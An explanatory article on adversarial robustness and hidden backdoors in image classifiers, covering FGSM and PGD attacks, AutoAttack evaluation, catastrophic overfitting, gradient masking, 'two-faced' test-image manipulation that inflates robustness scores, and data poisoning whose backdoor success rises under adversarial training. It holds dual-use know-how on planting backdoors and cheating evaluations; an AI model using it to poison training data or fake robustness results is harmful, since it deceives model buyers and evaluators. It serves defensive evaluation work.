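# Adversarial Robustness and Hidden Backdoors: Why a Model That Resists Perturbations May Still Be Unsafe

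## What a robustness score measures and what a backdoor is

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. Much of the research on both concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

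Adversarial robustness and backdoors both matter when someone adopts a model that someone else trained. Suppose a company downloads an image classifier advertised as robust, with a percentage in support, and wants to know whether that percentage makes the model safe. Such models are easy to find, since Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) released a library of more than 80 of them with a public leaderboard in *RobustBench*. The percentage is fair evidence that an outsider will find this model harder to fool with faint noise than an ordinary one. Because of what it counts, it is almost no evidence about backdoors.

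### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, after training, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to add up to a large one. A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ numbers by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$. No single number moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total change grows with $n$, and even a small image consists of thousands of numbers.

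The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that a test or training method allows. It must be stated with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual norms: L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, and L0 is the number of values that differ. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, RobustBench uses budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each colour value in a digital image has 256 possible levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels. Researchers choose budgets this small so that the correct label cannot plausibly change.

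Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to move each input value to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value in that direction by the full budget in one step.

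Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. PGD usually finds inputs with higher loss than FGSM does because the loss function is curved, so a direction that increases the loss at the start may not increase it a few levels away.

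### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and certificates

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that doing so exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. People instead report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed.

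A network's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 levels. It classified 87.3% of the untouched images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. RobustBench therefore runs a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, which includes two PGD variants, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one that works only by querying the model. Re-tests with AutoAttack have cut many published scores by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

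The network in that example owed its resistance to adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a given image, and PGD approximates it. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this worst case produces a small loss. In practice, each training step attacks the current batch of images and then trains on the attacked versions with their correct labels. This lowers accuracy on ordinary images; the same architecture reached 95.2% with normal training. The drop in accuracy has since shrunk but not disappeared. For the robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares at the same budget,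 clean accuracy ranges from 82% to 94% and robust accuracy from 27% to 64%. Even the most robust of these models misclassifies more than a third of the images under attack.

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no change within the budget alters the output on a given input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe two main methods. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how consistently they receive the same label. Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic directly, but requires much more computation as networks grow. The share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the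 Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, report both for a handwritten-digit classifier trained with a certifying method called interval bound propagation. They could certify 84.1% of the test digits, and 94.6% survived PGD.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack on neural networks. The victim is someone who pays for training or downloads a finished model, and the trigger can be any secret property of an input that the attacker chooses. In one demonstration, a street-sign classifier labeled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. Accuracy on signs without the note fell by less than one percentage point.

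The simplest trigger for an image is a small patch, and one formula covers it:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, $t$ holds the pattern, and the multiplication is done value by value. The pattern therefore replaces the photograph inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a 3×3 checkerboard as its main example of $t$. It also tests triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a faint overlay of a cartoon cat, where a transparency setting replaces the mask.

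Unlike FGSM, the patch formula does not use the model's weights, the loss or the correct label. FGSM computes a different change for each image, whereas the patch attacker chooses $m$ and $t$ in advance and can apply them to any image without querying the model during the attack.

The attacker usually makes the network respond to the patch by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered examples to it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides the methods into two families. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the trigger on pictures of all kinds and changes their labels to the target class, say "bird". The network learns to associate the patch with "bird" because nothing else in those pictures would explain the label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the trigger only on pictures of birds and leaves their labels unchanged.

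Dirty labels work well but make the poisoned images easier to find. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and ranked the whole set by how badly a small, separately trained classifier did on each. The 300 worst included about 20 of the poisoned images, plainly mislabelled. Clean labels avoid this problem but give the network less reason to learn the patch, because it can already recognise a bird in a picture labelled "bird". When Turner and colleagues restricted the old attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed, even with a quarter of the images poisoned. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the patch, in one version by running PGD on them against another network. The labels still looked right to a person, but the patch was now the easiest thing to learn. How necessary this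 step is seems to depend on the set-up, since Gao and colleagues report complete success for a plain checkerboard with correct labels and only 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

By "complete success" they mean an attack success rate of 100%. Turner and colleagues define that rate as the probability that the model outputs the target class on a triggered image, counting only images whose true class is something else:

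$$\Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

Here $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger. The condition matters because classifying a triggered image of a bird as "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. The same network had a clean accuracy of 94.8%, and a buyer who tests the model on ordinary photographs would see only this accuracy.

### Why a good score and a backdoor can coexist

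A robustness score and a backdoor concern different inputs. To compute the score, an evaluator who does not know the trigger tests a sample of images and small changes to each one. The backdoor works on whatever inputs its owner decides to make. A network can therefore keep the same label under every small change to the test images and still assign nearly any image with a particular patch to class 7, provided that adding the patch is not a small change.

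For an ordinary patch it is nowhere near small. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A 3×3 patch touches 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them, under 1% of the total. But it overwrites those 27, so a value can go from 0 to 255, a change of up to 255 levels where the usual L∞ budget allows 8. The L2 distance comes out too large as well. A black or white pixel over a mid-grey background changes each value by about 128 levels, and

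$$\sqrt{27} \times \frac{128}{255} \approx 2.6$$

against a common L2 budget of 0.5. Neither PGD nor a certificate at these budgets covers an image with that patch on it.

Fainter patches complicate the picture. Turner and colleagues also built triggers that nudge the existing pixels up or down by a fixed amount, and they illustrate amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 levels. The same arithmetic, applied to a single 3×3 patch in one corner, gives:

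| Change to each of the 27 values | L2 distance | Within L∞ budget of 8 levels? | Within L2 budget of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 0.16 | yes | yes |
| 16 levels | 0.33 | no | yes |
| 32 levels | 0.65 | no | no |
| 64 levels | 1.30 | no | no |
| 128 levels | 2.61 | no | no |
| 255 levels | 5.20 | no | no |

A patch that changes pixel values by 16 levels is a small change for a model tested in L2 but a large one for a model tested in L∞. An attacker can also poison the training data with a faint patch, which human reviewers may miss, and then use the same pattern at full strength on the deployed model. Turner and colleagues also measured attack success with the full-strength pattern.

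Weng and colleagues trained a digit classifier that had both certified robustness and a backdoor. They poisoned 5% of its training data with a 3×3 patch, keeping the labels correct. The certificates covered 84.1% of the test digits at a budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very large. The patch sent 92.4% of triggered digits to the target class. These two groups must overlap heavily, so most digits had a valid proof that no change within the budget would alter their label, but the patch, which was outside the budget, did alter it.

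A trigger inside the budget should lower robust accuracy under the strict definition, which covers every change within the budget. But the reported score drops only if the attack finds the trigger. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their work with PGD "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima", meaning rare spots where the loss is far higher than any the search found. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images, and the losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They ran this search on networks nobody had tampered with, so the results are decent evidence that such spots seldom arise by accident, but they have little bearing on whether someone could plant one deliberately. Cryptographic constructions exist in which only the holder of a secret key can find the trigger.

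A patch that fools a model is not necessarily a backdoor, because clean networks also fail outside the perturbation budget. An attacker can even use a clean model to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the model on most images. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Backdoor Learning* that such an attack looks like a backdoor, but they distinguish the two by the source of the weakness. An adversarial example exploits a mismatch between how a model and a person see the picture, and the attacker has to find it by optimisation. Backdoors instead rely on the network's capacity to learn an extra rule, which the attacker knows from the start. Gu and colleagues predicted in 2017 that this capacity would keep backdoors a threat even if somebody found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because the purpose of a neural network is to pick out features of the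 input and treat them specially.

### Three attackers

The company that downloaded the classifier faces three kinds of attackers. In the terms of NIST's taxonomy, one controls the testing data, another the training data, and the third the model itself.

An attacker who perturbs inputs has only the first of these. They attack the model after deployment by altering its inputs. With white-box access, which includes the weights, they can compute gradients and run PGD. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see the outputs, which is slower but often works. RobustBench assumes white-box access, so the advertised percentage is a reasonable measure of how well the model resists this attacker, as long as they keep to the stated norm and budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

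Someone who poisons data may never touch the model. They can contribute images to a public collection or put them on websites that others will scrape, and the poisoned share of the dataset can be tiny. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, because the training data must be poisoned first and someone must later present the trigger. Honest developers could follow Mądry's procedure exactly on a dataset they had no reason to doubt, measure the robust accuracy correctly, and still publish a model containing a backdoor that someone else planted.

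An attacker who supplies the finished model can do everything a poisoner can and more. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can alter the training data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Li and colleagues describe an attack that planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network by flipping just 84 bits out of the 88 million in its weights. They also observe that the defender's control shrinks as the attacker's grows, from datasets to training platforms to whole models. A firm that trains on a suspect dataset can still clean the data. A firm that downloads a model can examine and modify the file and filter the model's inputs, but a firm that rents access through an interface can only filter inputs.

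Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources a model's training and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private test set reaches a threshold $a^*$. The attacker designs the model to pass this test. Requiring a minimum robust accuracy as well makes the attacker's job harder, because adversarial training takes more computation and lowers clean accuracy. But the user still measures both accuracies on images without the trigger.

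## Networks that pass a weak attack and fail a strong one

A network with a correct robustness score can still contain a planted backdoor. The score may also be wrong, which is easier to check. Reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a supplier who tests with a weak attack can in good faith publish a high figure for a network that a stronger attack defeats on every image.

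### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes adversarial training slow because each training step needs a new attack with many gradient computations. Fast adversarial training saves time by using a single-step attack such as FGSM. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reports that leading fast methods take 0.7 to 0.8 hours per run, while training with PGD takes about two hours.

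The saving comes with a risk called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network loses nearly all its resistance to PGD but still classifies FGSM's images correctly. To see how this happens, Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and saved the weights at short intervals.

At first, FGSM and PGD changed images in similar directions. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.79. Training against FGSM therefore also protected the network against PGD. Over the next 200 to 300 batches, the cosine fell to 0.32, so FGSM's single step was becoming worse at finding where the loss was highest. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training images on which the attack even lowered the loss, a few of them before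 robustness collapsed. In Pan's network, accuracy under ten steps of PGD then fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%.

Training did not reverse the collapse because the training loss hardly changed. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% in relative terms. By then FGSM was no longer making the images harder, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

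The resulting scores can be at opposite ends of the scale. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two fast methods to train ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. FGSM-RS adds random noise to the image before taking its step. FGSM-MEP starts from a running average of perturbations from earlier passes through the data, and also penalises the network for changing its output between the start and end of the step. Both networks collapsed after about a dozen passes.

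| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, end of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP, end of training | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% | 3.74% | 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS, best checkpoint under PGD | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% | 12.63% |

The last row is a copy of the FGSM-RS network saved before it collapsed. It is the only one of the three with any real resistance, but a buyer who saw only the clean and FGSM columns would choose it last. Another FGSM-MEP run in the same paper ended at 71.19% under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack. FGSM-RS can produce a usable network at a smaller perturbation budget. Pan reproduces results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares over twenty fast methods under identical settings. The best FGSM-RS checkpoints there average 43.09% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the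 standard deviation between runs is 5.33 points, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

A few steps of PGD may not expose the problem either. One of Pan's collapsed networks scored 86% under three steps of PGD but failed under ten. Another, trained with a different fast method, passed the ten-step test, scoring 59.2% on 1,000 validation images held out from training. On the test set it scored 25.6% under fifty steps and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, which would be surprising because it never trained on those images.

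### Is this a kind of backdoor?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network behaves like one with a backdoor. In their account, the network develops two pathways, one that recognises the picture and another that recognises class-specific patterns in FGSM's perturbations. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which can therefore carry information about that label. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the FGSM attack raised the accuracy of their collapsed FGSM-RS network from 39.40% on untouched images to 47.41%.

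Their evidence for a separate pathway is less direct. FGSM's perturbations differed clearly between classes in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. They infer that a new part of the network dominates the gradient. But if the perturbations look alike for all classes, they cannot reveal much about the class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the class-specific patterns are only a small part of each perturbation.

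To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed the average perturbation for each class during training and penalised the network when individual perturbations resembled it. FGSM-RS then finished training without collapsing, with 33.99% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. This result supports their account only weakly, because NuAT, an older method not designed with triggers in mind, also stayed stable in all three runs of their comparison. A stronger test would be to extract one of the class patterns, add it to new images and see whether the output changes, but they leave that extraction to future work.

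They also tried techniques for removing backdoors. When a network collapsed, they trained all its layers on ordinary images for one pass and then resumed fast training. This kept all three FGSM-RS runs stable to the end, though they warn that collapse tends to return. They also found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from their layer's average, and that penalising these outliers prevented collapse. They suspect that the outliers form the second pathway. One of Pan's experiments suggests instead that the damage is spread through the network. Pan took a collapsed network and reset the fifth of its weight tensors that had changed most to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, because the weights that changed most need not be the outliers and the two papers used different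 budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

Even if the second pathway exists, nobody planted it. The owner of a backdoor chooses a trigger in advance and uses it to get a wrong answer. In a collapsed network, the supposed trigger leads to the correct answer, and producing it requires running FGSM on each image with the correct label. Zhao and colleagues consider the collapse most similar to "unlearnable examples", which are training images with correct labels and faint added patterns that the network learns instead of the pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on one such set classified only about 10% of ordinary images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. In practice, a collapsed network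 differs from a backdoored one because anyone can expose it by running a stronger attack, without knowing a secret.

### Gradient masking

Pan describes the collapsed network as a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set.

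One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converted each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros before passing it to the network. The conversion is discontinuous, so it has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% under its designers' attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the conversion in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

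They could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training with PGD, which is one reason it became the standard defence. Even so, evaluators could still get the wrong answer by running PGD badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these errors to the loss that PGD usually maximises, called cross-entropy. Its gradient is

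$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from these scores, and $y$ is the correct class. When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 would leave all of the network's decisions unchanged, but the computer would round most of the gradient to zero. PGD would then have no direction to follow, and the network would look robust.

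Croce and Hein therefore proposed a different loss. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, it equals

$$-\,\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three highest raw scores in descending order. Any factor that multiplies all the scores cancels out, so inflated confidence no longer hides the gradient. They also replaced PGD's fixed step size with one that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls. The two PGD variants in AutoAttack are built this way, one with each loss. Square Attack, the member of the suite that only sends queries, uses no gradients at all, so masking them does not stop it. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

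Croce and Hein tested 49 published models using four attacks with fixed settings and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against the improved PGD attack with cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against the same attack with the new loss. Another scored 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44% against the four attacks separately, but 18.50% against all four together, because different attacks broke different images.

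AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool, and the RobustBench leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. A good score against only FGSM or a few steps of PGD should no longer persuade a buyer that a model is robust.

### Two-faced examples

A strong attack can still give a misleading score if someone has tampered with the test images. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*, showed how to alter images so that a mediocre network looks highly robust on them. They assume that the cheater has both the trained network and the images that the evaluator will use. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the cheater looks for

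$$x_{\mathrm{tf}} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\Big[\max_{\|t\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta+t) \neq y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the cheater makes to an image before the test, and $t$ is the evaluator's attack. The expression in brackets is 1 if some attack within the budget would succeed and 0 otherwise. The cheater moves each image to a place where the network's answer is hard to change. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by alternating two PGD searches, one for the $t$ that raises the loss most and one for the $\delta$ that lowers it again.

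They tested a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using a budget of 8/255 for both the cheater and the evaluator. Its true robust accuracy under twenty steps of PGD was 51.72%, and on the altered images it was 82.81%. The attacks that make up AutoAttack were misleading too:

| Evaluator's attack | Original images | Two-faced images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.72% | 82.81% |
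| Improved PGD, cross-entropy | 51.00% | 81.47% |
| FAB (looks for the smallest change) | 48.60% | 77.39% |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 55.02% | 82.68% |

These attacks work as they should, since the altered images are harder to attack. But the network will not face those images in use.

A cheater's inflated score should not exceed the network's clean accuracy on the original images, because if the network misclassifies an original image, an ideal attack can undo $\delta$ and restore the error. The score can come very close to this limit. Zhou and colleagues raised the score of one RobustBench model from 62.60% to 89.14%, and Croce and Hein give its clean accuracy as 89.69%. Scores are harder to inflate for networks without adversarial training. The score of an ordinary ResNet-18 tested with an L2 budget rose only from 0.08% to 17.38%. The trick is therefore most useful to a supplier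 whose network is fairly robust but falls short of what a buyer requires.

The cheater does not need the exact network either. When Zhou and colleagues made the altered images with a different network, VGG-16, the ResNet-18 still scored 73.55%. Training with a larger budget than the evaluator's makes a network less susceptible but does not solve the problem, and a dishonest supplier has no reason to do it.

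### Measuring robustness properly

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It covers only the norm and budget the evaluator chooses. *Auto-ART* tested under several norms and found a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points that did not appear under a single norm.

If the model includes an unusual defence, such as random noise or a step that cleans up the input, the evaluator also needs an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded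 that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A buyer should therefore ask who tried to break the defence, how they adapted their attack to it, and whether they had any stake in its success.

Some warning signs of masked gradients are easy to check for. Athalye and colleagues point out that accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows without limit, because an attacker who can change an image completely can always cause an error. An attack with access to the weights should do at least as well as one that can only send queries, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large one. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably missing errors it could cause, and the robustness score is too high. Passing them all does not prove that the score is right. The collapsed FGSM-RS network, for example, passes the last check because PGD beats FGSM by 76 points.

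The evaluator should run these tests on the delivered weights rather than rely on a description of how the supplier trained them. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) made small changes to CIFAR-10's training images, kept the labels correct, then ran standard PGD adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%. The harm was much smaller when they altered only a fifth of the images. Still, a supplier who followed the usual procedure on a manipulated dataset could sincerely believe the network was more robust than it was.

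Finally, the supplier should not choose the test images. Even a public test set is not a sufficient safeguard if the evaluator downloads it from the supplier, because two-faced changes are small and the labels remain correct. The buyer can instead get the set from its original source and compare the files. A better option is to collect new images where the model will be used and keep them private until the supplier has delivered the final weights.

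## Whether adversarial training strengthens or removes a backdoor

A network with genuine robust accuracy probably owes it to adversarial training, but its training images may still have contained somebody's trigger. Adversarial training might weaken the resulting backdoor, since it teaches the network to keep its answer when someone alters an image, and adding a trigger is an alteration. It might also strengthen the backdoor, since it discourages the network from relying on faint details but not on conspicuous ones such as a bold patch. Researchers have found both effects, with backdoor success rates after adversarial training ranging from 0% to 100% in their experiments.

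### The trade-off experiments

Weng and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on poisoned images, one normally and the other with PGD. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (small grey-scale images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the other two. The trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet.

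They poisoned 5% of the training images and kept all the labels correct. They left out the step that Turner and colleagues had used to make clean-label poisoning work, which was to first make the poisoned images hard to recognise. Without that step, the attack is weak and often failed against ordinary training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
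| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The sticker had almost no effect on the ordinary ImageNet network, but it made the adversarially trained one classify about two thirds of the images as the target class. An attacker who can only slip correctly labelled pictures into a public dataset would therefore have more success against a developer who trains for robustness.

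Weng and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice in several ways. Adversarial training raised the success rate every time. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Variation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 sticker | 47.1% | 99.9% |
| One-pixel sticker | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| Sticker in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% |
| 1% of the data poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% |
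| Watermark instead of a sticker | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Blue channel set to zero in one corner | 33.5% | 72.4% |

The effect was weaker for the subtlest triggers on ImageNet. The attack success rate rose from 3.7% to only 18.2% for a 7×7 sticker, and from 1.1% to 16.4% for the blue-channel trigger.

Some of their other results fit a trade-off less neatly. They also tested denoising layers, which smooth the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, a network with these layers alone had no accuracy under PGD, yet the backdoor succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the plain network. So a network can become more susceptible to a trigger without gaining robustness. On MNIST, adding adversarial training to the denoising layers raised backdoor success only from 9.6% to 20.8%.

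### A certified network with a backdoor

The certified digit classifier from the same paper shows a similar pattern. It had proofs of robustness for 84.1% of the test digits and a backdoor success rate of 92.4%, compared with 36.3% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, certified training raised the backdoor success rate from 81.8% to 100%, while 25.8% of the test images had certificates.

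The proofs are valid, but they don't cover the sticker. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value $x$ with the interval from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$, then computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can alter the answer.

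A black pixel in the corner of a digit image has the value 0. At a perturbation budget of 0.4, the proof covers every value up to 0.4 for that pixel. If a sticker turns the pixel white, its value becomes 1, which the proof does not cover.

The proof also takes the weights as given. It limits how much a change to the input can affect this particular network, but the attacker has already influenced the weights through the training data. To rule out a backdoor, a certificate would have to cover changes to both the training data and the input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited L2 distance, and then alter the test image within the same distance limit. Certificates of this type do address backdoors, but only within those limits. The paper's CIFAR-10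 experiments include an L2 limit of 0.5, which is far too small to cover an opaque 3×3 patch.

### Why robust training might favour a trigger

Weng and colleagues explain their results by the kind of features each network learns. Ordinary networks rely heavily on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can destroy. PGD destroys these patterns during training, so the network has to rely on features that survive the attack. A sticker survives, and because it always appears with the target class in the poisoned images, it is a very useful feature to learn.

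Their account fits well with the step they left out, in which the attacker runs PGD on the poisoned images beforehand. Adversarial training runs PGD on every image in every batch, including the poisoned ones, so the developer in effect does this step for the attacker, each time against the current network rather than once against a substitute.

As evidence, Weng and colleagues present saliency maps for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture. These maps show how strongly each pixel affects the network's prediction. In the adversarially trained network, the important pixels followed the outlines a person would notice, which suggests that the network relies on larger and more stable features. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two pictures. It is also indirect, because the maps show that robust networks favour visible shapes, which other researchers had already observed, but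 not that this preference causes the rise in backdoor success.

The blue-channel trigger doesn't fit the account well. It removes the blue from a few pixels, leaving a pattern that people hardly notice, and Weng and colleagues class it as a non-robust feature. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 more than doubled with adversarial training, although by their reasoning the training should have made the network ignore the trigger. They acknowledge that triggers other than high-level ones can also work.

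The difficulty may come from using "robust" in two senses. Setting a blue value to zero can change it by as much as 255 levels, depending on the picture, but PGD at the usual budget can move it back by only 8. The trigger is therefore very stable under the attack used in training, even though it is inconspicuous to a person. If the network learns whatever PGD cannot remove, the result is expected, and the saliency maps' resemblance to human perception is irrelevant.

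### The reviewers' objections

The three reviewers who assessed Weng and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted its measurements more readily than its explanation. After Weng and colleagues replied, one reviewer wrote that the trade-off is clearly "real". Another still considered the explanation too weak because it was "only based on an image example". All three wanted to know more about what causes the effect.

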